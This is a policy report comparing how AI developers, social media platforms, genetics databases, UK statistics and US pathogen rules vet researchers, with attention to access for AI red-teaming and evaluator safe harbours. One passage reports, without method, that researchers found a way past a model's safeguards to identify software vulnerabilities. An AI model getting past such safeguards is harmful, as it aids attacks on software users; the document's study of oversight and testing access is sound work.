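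The university chooses who receives the credits, and applicants get up to 500 words to explain how they will maintain safe AI practices. Lead applicants also need a qualifying academic post and evidence that they have won or applied for an outside grant as lead applicant in the past three years. But under the terms of the Data Sciences Institute's *Claude API Credit Award*, the credits go straight into the winner's own Claude account, and the institute adds no terms of use to Anthropic's. Each researcher therefore deals with Anthropic directly. If the company suspended a winner's account over a red-teaming project, the institute would have no formal part in the dispute, though Anthropic might respond quickly to a university that had just accepted $1 million in credits.

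The Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of 21 colleges and universities, gives faculty and students credits on Google Cloud through its *AI Computing Access Program*. Faculty can apply for spring 2027 between 1 and 14 December 2026. A committee of faculty from the member institutions judges the proposals, according to the Alliance's *AI Computing Access Program Application Form*, and winners can use the credits for language models on Google's Vertex AI service. The state's Office of Higher Education funds the program. Most importantly, the Alliance manages the credits through its own central cloud accounts, according to its *CAIA AI Computing Access Program* (2026).

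In Connecticut, a public body pays, academics choose the projects and an independent organisation runs the accounts. This scheme is the closest to the partner-held keys in the 2024 proposal but, like NAIRR, it has announced no agreement with the developer about testing. The Alliance's members mostly want computing power for courses and research, and it is unclear what would happen to its accounts if Google's systems flagged a red-teaming project. A suspension might interrupt teaching at several colleges, which would give the committee a good reason to reject such a project.

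The next table shows who makes the main decisions in each scheme. "No" in the last column means the scheme does not itself authorise tests of the model's safeguards.

| Scheme | Who admits organisations or projects | Who chooses the users | Tests of the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, working with the US government in the top tier | The organisation's administrators, on most business plans | No |
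| Daybreak | OpenAI | The organisation's owner | No |
| GPT-Rosalind academic plan | OpenAI | Lead scientist | No |
| Anthropic's safety research credits | Anthropic | Account holder | No |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Anthropic | Lead scientist | No |
| Toronto credit award | University committee | Award winner | No |
| Connecticut programme | Faculty committee | Faculty member who wins the award | No |
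| Anthropic's internal exemption | Anthropic, at an employee's request | Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, with limits on publication |

Many programmes don't mention who is responsible for misuse. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access schemes and found that between five and seven did not state who was liable.

### What the EU's code of practice asks

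The European Union has written something close to a safe harbour for some testers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", or a danger of large-scale harm. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and developers may show that they comply with the law by other means.

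Appendix 3.5 covers the external evaluations in a developer's own risk assessment. A developer that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators examine its model, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The developer is exempt if it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They get adequate access, which can include the model's step-by-step reasoning, its internal calculations and a version with the fewest safety measures.

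Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, and is more useful to independent researchers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises what developers promise:

- to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available
- to publish the criteria by which they select evaluators
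- to use the results only for assessing systemic risk, and not to train models on the evaluators' prompts or the answers without consent
- to take no legal or technical action against evaluators for testing in good faith or publishing what they find

The last promise resembles the legal and technical safe harbours of the 2024 proposal, since suspending an account is the most obvious technical way to retaliate. The conditions are also similar. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, mishandle sensitive data, endanger the public or use their findings to pressure anyone, and they must follow the developer's disclosure rules. Those rules must allow publication within 30 business days (about six weeks), unless an elevated risk justifies a longer delay. The 2024 proposal expected researchers to keep details confidential for up to 90 days.

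But the developer still selects the evaluators. The code requires it to publish its criteria, which would let a rejected researcher see whether it had applied them fairly. The promise also seems to protect only the evaluators that a developer admits, so it probably wouldn't cover a student who tests a model through an ordinary account. And because it concerns systemic risk, it would presumably cover an evaluation of help with cyberattacks but might not cover a study of scam messages in a dozen languages.

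The promise has some legal backing because the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview. The Commission could then request information from developers or demand access to their models. A researcher whose account a developer had suspended could alert the Commission to a breach, but the overview describes no procedure for getting the account back.

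### How the US government became involved

The US government intervened in access decisions twice in June 2026. RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes both cases in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Early that month, the White House published an executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the government examine certain models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently.

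On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

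By Anthropic's account, the government imposed the restrictions after Amazon researchers reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions after some weeks, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, as ERP Today's *life sciences AI* notes.

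A single reported bypass led to Anthropic's customers losing access for weeks. Organisations that hope to vet testers for developers may therefore find that developers want more control over who tests their models and who hears about the results. A university's approval also would not have helped researchers keep access during the suspension. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a foreign doctoral student would have lost access because of hers, whatever her university thought of her project.

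The US government has since taken on a regular role in some access decisions. In April, Anthropic had given a small group of organisations access to its most capable model through Project Glasswing, and in August it announced plans for wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Glasswing members later moved into the Specialized Access tier without a new review. Anthropic reviews other applicants to that tier in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but it is unclear from this wording whether officials can veto an applicant.

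RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give some people more access than others, but objects that outsiders often can't find out who sets the tiers, what the criteria are or how to challenge a refusal. It also warns that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate alone with the government and may give way under pressure. RUSI prefers the position of the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models and whose powers are set out in a published law. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The power to appoint experts comes closer than any American scheme to letting an outside body choose the testers, but it serves the regulator's own investigations, and researchers can't apply to the AI Office for an account.

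## What happened when social media companies let outside bodies vet researchers?

Social media researchers have depended on companies' permission for longer than AI testers have, and companies have often withdrawn it. Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). But Meta (called Facebook until 2021) has also let academic bodies choose researchers, and since October 2025 regulators have been able to choose them under EU law. These schemes are the closest precedents for what Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to do.

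### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed the first scheme in 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. An academic had broken his agreement with Facebook by selling users' data to a political consultancy, so the company had good reason to be wary of academics.

The scheme addresses a problem that King and Persily (2019) describe in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*. A company's employees and consultants can see its data but need approval to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data. Under King and Persily's scheme, senior academics on a commission would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish research based on what they saw. Other academics would apply for particular datasets and publish without Facebook's approval.

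King and Persily chaired the new organisation, Social Science One. Facebook and the foundations that funded the project appointed the chairs, who then appointed the commission's other members. Eight foundations with different politics, including the Omidyar Network and the Charles Koch Foundation, pooled their money so that neither Facebook nor any single foundation paid for a study. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a US nonprofit, handled the grants and helped with peer review.

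To get a senior researcher through the vetting, a university or other institution had to apply on the researcher's behalf and sign the data agreement itself. The researcher also needed approval from an ethics board. Peer reviewers then judged the project's merit and the researcher's ethical record, and specialists reviewed the ethics of the projects that passed. The commission made the final decision, and Facebook had no vote.

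Facebook also chose the general topic and could step in if a project would break the law, interfere with a lawsuit, violate privacy or harm the company's "competitive standing". That last condition could cover a lot of unwelcome research. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to say so publicly, but it could not make the company hand over data.

Social Science One approved researchers before the data was ready. In April 2019, a year after its public launch, it announced its first projects, which involved more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions. That August, King and Persily were still "in the process of making available" the datasets. The same month, the funders told Facebook that they would start winding down their support if it did not deliver the data by 30 September. Facebook missed the deadline, saying that protecting users' privacy was harder than it had expected.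 It released the main dataset, on links that people had shared on Facebook, in February 2020, ten months after the projects were announced.

The dataset also turned out to be wrong. In September 2021 Facebook told researchers that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not estimate. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published. Researchers who had spent months on the data had to check whether their findings still held.

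This mistake is a more serious worry for the delegation model than the delay is. King and Persily had expected the commission to certify to other academics that Facebook's data was legitimate, and the commission's members had far more access than an ordinary vetting body would have. The error still went unnoticed for a year and a half, until an outsider compared the data with public information. A university that authorises accounts for AI testing would be in a weaker position, since it would probably know only what the developer told it about the model. Its researchers could at least compare the answers they got with those from an ordinary account.

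Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the model was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but might not suit other types of data. By the same reasoning, a commission with confidentiality agreements would be excessive for most AI testing, because an ordinary API key does not expose anyone's private messages.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

King and Persily also recommended two academics to Meta for its next large project, a set of studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. The two, Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, then put together a team of 17 outside academics, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. So there was no open competition this time, and academics who did not know the organisers had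 no obvious way to join.

Meta sponsored the research, and its employees worked on it alongside the academics. Only the employees handled the raw data. The academics had insisted at the start that they would publish whatever they found without interference from Meta.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's observer, followed it throughout and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but concluded that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations" because the researchers had "independence by permission" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

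Wagner's main objection, as quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was that Meta "set the agenda". His best example is the order of the papers. Meta's researchers expected that experiments that changed people's feeds would probably find no large effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. In the university's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner suggests that this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring for the company and so weaken the case for regulation, though he does not claim to know Meta's motives. *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*, another press report from the university, adds that he found Meta had mostly kept its promises.

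Meta described the arrangement more favourably in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023), which it published as the first papers came out. It said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that it had not paid them. It also quoted Wagner's summary of the results, including his statement that the changes to people's feeds had not reduced polarisation.

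Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the experiments as more evidence that key features of the company's platforms did not, on their own, cause harmful polarisation. The academics who produced the studies disagreed with this interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

Wagner's account and Meta's are compatible. Meta does not seem to have changed anyone's findings, but it decided that the project would happen, which data the academics could use, and to some extent which results the public heard about first. A partner university could have the same problem with an AI developer. If the developer approved keys for one model and not another, or for tests of bias but not tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, researchers could report their results honestly and still give the public a misleading picture.

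### Who vets users of the Meta Content Library?

According to the University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*, Meta partnered with the university to support the Social Media Archive (SOMAR), which belongs to ICPSR, a data consortium there. SOMAR now takes applications from researchers who want to reuse data from the 2020 election studies.

Michigan then also began vetting researchers for the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Meta's platforms. Every application had to go through Michigan's ICPSR for independent review, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta’s API Products*. Longpre and colleagues cited this as the Michigan precedent.

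Michigan no longer reviews applications. Meta's *Get access* now names the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French organisation that runs secure systems for confidential data, as the independent reviewer. Researchers apply through a portal that Meta hosts. CASD takes two to three weeks to decide whether they are eligible, and Meta then takes another two to three weeks for "processing". This may only mean setting up accounts, but it is unclear whether Meta could reject someone CASD had approved.

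Applicants must belong to an accredited, not-for-profit academic institution or to another nonprofit whose main work is scientific or public-interest research. After the reviewers approve the lead researcher, each collaborator needs separate approval. A lead researcher who changes institutions has to apply again. If a paper relies only on the library, Meta does not ask to see it before publication.

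Researchers can use Meta's own secure system for free or pay to use Michigan's. Since March 2026, Michigan has charged $371 a month, plus $1,000 to set up a new user, according to SOMAR. A new user would pay $5,452 in the first year. The fees cover computing, storage, security monitoring and staff, and an AI vetting body would have some of the same costs. If it passed them on to users, as Michigan does, a doctoral student who got permission for free might still have to pay to use it.

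Delegated vetting can be quick and routine. Applicants to the library get a decision in a few weeks, much faster than Social Science One managed, probably because the library holds public posts and every approved researcher gets the same product. But Meta decides what goes into the library, and it could replace Michigan with CASD without giving up that control. A vetting body that a company can replace may hesitate to approve the company's harshest critics, even if nobody asks it to be careful.

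### Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act takes these decisions away from the company. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

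There are two routes. Researchers who want data that is already public apply directly to the company. They do not have to belong to a research institution, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), so a campaign group could qualify. Researchers who want data that the company keeps private need a national regulator to grant them "vetted researcher" status. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish regulator, lists seven conditions. Each researcher must:

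- belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is funding the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and explain how
- show that the research needs the data, in the amount and for the period requested
- use the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures that companies take against them
- promise to publish the results free of charge

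Universities help their researchers meet these conditions. A university might, for example, confirm that it employs the applicant and write a letter promising suitable security. But the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for most large platforms, decides who qualifies. Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but its opinion does not bind the Irish one.

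The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure. The regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to decide on an application, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the dates, and how the researcher will use the data. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure system that gives each user a separate identity and logs what they do.

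The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create a serious security or confidentiality problem. The regulator then decides whether the objection is justified. Commercial concerns may lead to stricter security but don't automatically justify a refusal. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, but the outcome does not bind the regulator. In Ireland the company can also go to court, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. The regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

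A company that ignores its duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. Neither Social Science One nor Michigan had a comparable penalty to use against Meta.

### The first applications

The first results were disappointing. Two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election, including user reports and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

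Some of the reasons were substantial. The Irish regulator found that the team had not adequately justified the amount of data or shown that it could keep the data secure. Another reason was paperwork. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they failed to prove it because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the languages the regulator accepts. They were better prepared than most applicants, since two of them had taken part in an official pilot of the scheme.

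Goanta and Iamnitchi, who do not blame the regulator, had treated the form like a grant application. They concluded that it was really a legal procedure, and that researchers should start it only with help from their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. Few researchers know all these people. A project across several universities also needs contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks. A large university can probably manage this, but a small one might not try.

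Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They still had not approved any in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Regulators were questioning applicants over several rounds, and Ireland was handling most of the work. Almost eleven months after the portal opened, the only one of these schemes that could force a company to share private data had not yet given researchers any.

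It is too early to call the procedure a failure. It is new to everyone involved, the Irish regulator published its guidance only in February 2026, and some of the first applicants were testing how the rules worked. Michigan and CASD also had an easier task, because they were vetting people for access to a ready-made collection of public posts, while the Irish regulator has to judge a different request for private data each time.

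Companies have meanwhile disputed what they must give researchers. While the rules were being written, according to Bruns's notes, platforms argued that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, although the same platforms regularly sold data to customers. The law never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms have used this gap to offer mainly anonymous, aggregated numbers in datasets they designed themselves. These datasets suit some statistical work but do not help a researcher who wants to read moderation guidelines.

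The European Commission has enforced the simpler duty to share public data. It fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers such data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and poor advertising records, so it is unclear how much of it was for obstructing researchers.

The law now also applies to an AI product. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The act has no category for chatbots, and the Commission chose this one because ChatGPT can search the web, so it is unclear how much of the product the duties cover.

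If the rules cover ordinary conversations, a vetted researcher could ask for OpenAI's records of how often ChatGPT refused to write scam messages in each language. This would answer part of the doctoral student's question from the earlier example without her sending any suspicious prompts. But she couldn't choose the wording of the requests or repeat one fifty times. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, but the delegated act doesn't stop a company from suspending an account used for red teaming.

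### Access to data and access to a model

The table compares the arrangements. For the Content Library, it describes the current process unless it states otherwise.

| | Social Science One | 2020 election studies | Meta Content Library | EU vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the vetting body | Facebook and the foundations, which appointed the chairs | Meta, on King and Persily's recommendation | Meta | EU law |
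| Who decides on researchers | Academic commission | Two lead academics | CASD; previously Michigan | Regulator in the platform's EU base |
| Who holds the data | Facebook | Meta; Michigan handles later reuse | Meta, with access through its own system or Michigan's | Platform, or a secure system that the regulator accepts |
| Who pays | Eight foundations | Meta, though it did not pay the academics | Free on Meta's system; users pay Michigan | Researchers find their own funding |
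| Applicants and approvals | Over 60 researchers in the first round; number of applicants unclear | 17 academics, without open applications | Unclear | 49 applications by May 2026; no approvals by mid-September |
| Time | About 22 months from launch to main dataset | Almost three years from the election to the first papers | Four to six weeks | 80 working days for a decision, or longer |

In the three Meta schemes, outsiders chose the researchers and Meta controlled what they received. The delays at Social Science One and the users missing from its data were due to Meta, and better vetting would not have prevented either problem. AI developers would have the same control under partial delegation.

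But vetting should be easier for access to a model than for access to data. Once a researcher has downloaded a dataset, the company can't get it back, and a leak could expose millions of people. This is why the social media schemes check so much in advance and often keep the data on secure systems. ICPSR explains, for instance, that Michigan's staff review all results by hand before researchers can take them out of the system. An AI developer already sees every prompt and can cut off a researcher's API key within seconds if something looks wrong.

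A vetting body for ordinary API keys could approve people faster than the Irish regulator does, because a wrong decision would be easier to reverse. But a researcher who has already obtained working attack code would still have it after losing the key. Deeper levels of access seem to carry a risk more like that of a leaked dataset, so slower checks would make sense there.

An AI developer that can easily cancel accounts also has more power over the research, because it can end a study halfway through. A social media company can't stop someone from analysing a dataset already on a university's computers.

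The delegated act offers one way to limit this, by giving companies a short list of grounds for objecting and letting someone else rule on their objections. An agreement between a developer and a university could do the same for approved keys. The developer could suspend a key immediately in an emergency but would have to give its reasons to an outside arbiter within a few days. The agreement could also include Social Science One's rule that the vetting body must tell the public when the company breaks the agreement. But publicity did not get Facebook to meet its funders' deadline, so a university would be unwise to rely on that rule alone.

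## How do genetics, official statistics and laboratory biology vet researchers?

Some fields routinely vetted researchers long before social media companies tried it. The US government has regulated work with dangerous pathogens since 2003 and controlled access to a central store of genetic data since 2007. The UK passed its current law on research with government data in 2017. In all three systems, universities and other institutions do part of the vetting but rarely all of it.

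### Genetic data: two approvals for each request

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and health data from people who volunteered for medical studies. Researchers who want individual records need approval from their own institution and then from NIH.

NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires the applicant to be a permanent employee, at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, who oversees staff or trainees. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows may work with the data but can't apply for it. The applicant describes the project and chooses the datasets. According to NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), collaborators at other institutions must file their own requests.

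The system then sends the request to the institution's signing official, an administrator who can make commitments on its behalf. If the official co-signs, a data access committee at NIH decides whether to approve it. The committee mainly checks whether the project fits what the volunteers agreed to. If they consented only to cancer research, for example, it will reject a diabetes project, however good it is. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher must renew it or close the project and report on the work.

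The institution's review is usually brief. NIH (2026) estimates that a signing official spends 30 minutes on a new request. That is long enough to confirm that the applicant works there and to read the summary, but probably not to assess the science. The institution can still block a request. Since January 2025, researchers have had to attest that their institution's computers meet a federal security standard (University of Michigan, *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*). At the University of California San Diego, the office that signs requests won't approve any until the applicant's systems comply (UCSD, *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*).

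GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that NIH received about 47,200 requests for data from its restricted repositories, including dbGaP, in fiscal year 2023. The committees approved around 78% of them. Many rejected applicants could fix the problem and reapply, because common reasons for rejection include an inadequate letter from an ethics board and mistakes such as naming oneself as the signing official.

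Waiting times vary more. NCBI, the part of NIH that runs dbGaP, put the committee stage at two weeks on average in 2017, not counting the wait for the signing official. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, one researcher describes several committees that answered within three business days and one, for cancer data, that took two months. Universities cause some of the delay. In 2019 researchers at UC Santa Cruz wrote in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* that a straightforward application for cancer data took two to three months on average, partly because the university's lawyers had to review the contract. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture*, a more recent genetics paper, reports waits of three to nine weeks for the datasets it used.

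NIH has recorded few violations. By July 2018 it had found 38 among 42,292 approved requests, about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. GAO counted another 40 between then and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite the database in a publication. The more serious ones included seven projects that went beyond the approved research, seven security breaches, and three cases in which unapproved people saw the data. NIH imposed penalties, such as suspending access, in eight of the 40 cases.

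These figures probably understate the problem, because NIH learned of violations from researchers' progress reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers, and didn't proactively check whether they had, for example, encrypted the data. The low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that the vetting works. GAO recommended that NIH monitor compliance more actively, and NIH cited that recommendation in a draft policy in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). AI developers would have much better evidence about approved testers, since they can see every prompt.

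NIH also doesn't trust every institution's signature equally. In April 2024 it told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia and four other countries, after a few requests raised doubts about whether the applicants were who they claimed to be. Until then, according to GAO, the committees had approved requests from these countries at about the same rate as others. NIH said checking them properly took too much work. AI developers might likewise refuse whole countries to avoid checking universities they don't know.

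### Library cards

A researcher who wants data from ten studies may have to prove ten times that she is a real researcher. Cabili, Carey and colleagues (2018), in *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards*, proposed checking this only once. Their library card would be an electronic record of a researcher's identity, employer and training. It would also show how each claim was verified, because an institution's confirmation is stronger evidence than the researcher's own word.

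The Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, built a version of the library card into its Data Use Oversight System (DUOS). According to Broad's slides for the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI (2020)), the signing official normally reviews every request, but with a library card the official approves the researcher once. The researcher can then send any number of requests straight to the committees.

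DUOS also translates requests and consent terms into standard codes, so software can check whether they match. For example, a request for commercial diabetes research would conflict with a dataset coded for non-commercial use. In Broad's first trial, human experts judged the same requests in parallel with the software.

Four NIH committees had tested DUOS by December 2023, according to NHGRI (2023), and the Broad Institute was still offering library cards to signing officials in August 2025. But users don't need a card to request GTEx, a widely used dataset, according to Terra, a platform for analysing genetic data. It is unclear how much time the cards save, since NHGRI describes shorter reviews as a hope.

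DUOS library cards separate the question of whether an applicant is a genuine researcher from the question of whether a particular project should go ahead. The 2024 proposal for AI testing combines the two. A university can easily answer the first question, and its answer would be equally useful to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The answer to the second depends on the project, and under DUOS the institution doesn't provide it.

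Databrary, a library of video recordings from behavioural research, gives institutions that have signed an access agreement the final say over which of their researchers may see restricted data (Databrary's *Institutions*). Each institution also needs an ethics board that meets US-equivalent standards. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues propose, and it shows that a data provider can hand over the decision even when the recordings are sensitive.

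### Official statistics: approving the person, the project and the place

The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share data for research after removing names and other identifying details. Researchers might link tax records to school results, for example. The UK Statistics Authority has to accredit the researcher, the project and the organisation that holds or prepares the data. By July 2026 it had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, nearly 1,300 projects and 12 organisations, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026).

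To become accredited, a researcher applies to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which requires a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The applicant takes a free course on handling confidential data, passes a test, and signs a declaration promising to protect the data. The process takes three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's page on *researcher approvals and training*. Accreditation lasts five years, and the researcher's name normally goes on a public register.

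People without the required background can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation supervises all their projects. The supervisor must accept responsibility if the person they supervise breaks the rules. A similar arrangement might suit doctoral students who want to test AI models.

The course teaches the Five Safes, a framework for reducing the risk of research with confidential data. The questions in the table are simplified, and the last column gives a possible equivalent for AI testing.

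| Safe | Question | Possible equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| People | Can we trust the researchers to follow the rules? | Checking the tester's identity, training and record |
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Reviewing the test plan |
| Settings | Does the place of work prevent unauthorised use? | A separate key for each project, with monitoring |
| Data | How much could the data reveal about someone? | The depth of access, such as filters on or off |
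| Outputs | Could the published results identify anyone? | Rules on publishing working attacks |

A strong protection can make up for a weaker one. A reviewer may accept a less experienced researcher if the data reveals little and the setting is secure. Most proposals for AI testing rely heavily on choosing trustworthy people, but a vetting body could be less strict about whom it approves if it limited their access and the number of requests they could send.

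Projects go through a separate process, described in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026). The organisation that runs the secure setting first checks the application against a standard tool. If the project clearly meets the criteria, the Authority accredits it without individual review by the panel. Other applications go to the panel, which includes senior researchers and representatives of government departments. The panel asks whether the project would benefit the public, has analytical merit, is feasible, protects privacy and has passed an ethical review. Members have five working days to respond, and everyone assigned to the application must approve it.

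Some of the organisations that do the first check, such as the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre, are based at universities, which makes the UK scheme a useful model of partial delegation. The outside organisation handles routine cases with a checklist and sends difficult ones to the panel. The Authority also keeps checking these organisations. The UK Data Service (2025), which provides access to data from many public bodies, has a review every year and a full re-accreditation every five years.

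The UK Statistics Authority can withdraw accreditation from a person, a project or an organisation, after taking advice from the panel. In its proposed new criteria, on which it consulted until 23 October 2026, it lists grounds such as dishonesty in an application, breaking an access agreement and letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data. Some unauthorised disclosures of personal information are also crimes. Applicants can appeal against a refusal only on the grounds that the panel didn't follow its procedures or made a similar error in the process.

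### Dangerous pathogens: the institution chooses, the FBI checks

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could cause severe harm, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. According to its annual report, the program covered 230 institutions, 36% of them academic, and 8,902 people at the end of 2024.

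An institution has to register before anyone there can start work. It names a responsible official to oversee compliance and tells the government which pathogens it wants, who would handle them, what they would do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit to check the information, and the institution normally has to renew its registration every three years. Changes such as a new pathogen or research aim also need approval, and the agencies approved 960 of them in 2024.

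Registration can take years. Of the 15 new applications that the agencies considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019.

The institution decides which of its staff have a "legitimate need" to handle the pathogens, in the words of the U.S. Code. It sends their names to the government, and each person sends the FBI a form and two sets of fingerprints. The FBI searches its records for facts that legally disqualify someone. Clearance lasts three years, and the institution must refuse access to anyone the FBI rules out.

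The FBI ruled out 18 people in 2024, and the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions and three used illegal drugs. One was under indictment, and the last fell under a restriction related to mental health. Four people appealed, and all lost.

This check can't detect a person with a clean record and bad intentions, so a similar one would do little to distinguish an AI safety tester from a scammer with no convictions. Much of the programme's protection comes from other controls, including 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. Certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval even in a registered laboratory.

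If an institution breaks the rules, the agencies can ask for a correction plan, suspend all or part of its registration, revoke it, or refer the case to investigators who can seek fines. They didn't suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. The programme reports that work in its laboratories has caused no deaths among workers since 2003 and no known illness among the public. This good record is mainly evidence about laboratory safety, and nobody knows how many people with bad intentions the background checks kept away.

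### Who has the final say?

The table compares the three schemes. The payment row is partly inference, especially for pathogens, because that programme's annual report does not give its costs.

| | dbGaP | UK accreditation | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the institution vouches for | The applicant's job, the request and the security of its computers | Supervision of provisional researchers; secure settings also check projects | Each person's need for access, and the safety of its laboratories |
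| What the state checks itself | Whether the project fits the volunteers' consent | Qualifications, training, secure settings and the harder projects | Criminal and other records, laboratories and planned work |
| What approval covers | A project and its datasets, for one year | Person, project and place, separately | A place and its planned work, plus each person |
| How approval ends | It expires, or NIH suspends access | It expires, or the Authority withdraws it | It expires, or the agencies suspend or revoke it; the institution must exclude anyone the FBI rules out |
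| Who pays | NIH provides data free; institutions pay for secure computers | Researcher training is free; secure settings may charge | Institutions pay for their laboratories; federal agencies carry out checks and inspections |

Institutions generally confirm who works for them and supervise those people, while a public body makes the final decision or runs the background check. dbGaP fits this description best, because a university can stop a request by declining to sign it but can't approve one alone.

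The Select Agent Program is only a partial precedent for letting institutions authorise accounts. The institution makes the main judgement about who should have access, and the FBI can overrule it only for reasons set out in law. But the government must first inspect the institution's laboratories and approve the work.

A public body makes the final decision in the UK scheme too, but the researcher's employer has a smaller role than in the American schemes. The organisation that runs the secure setting does more of the vetting, and it may have no other connection to the researcher.

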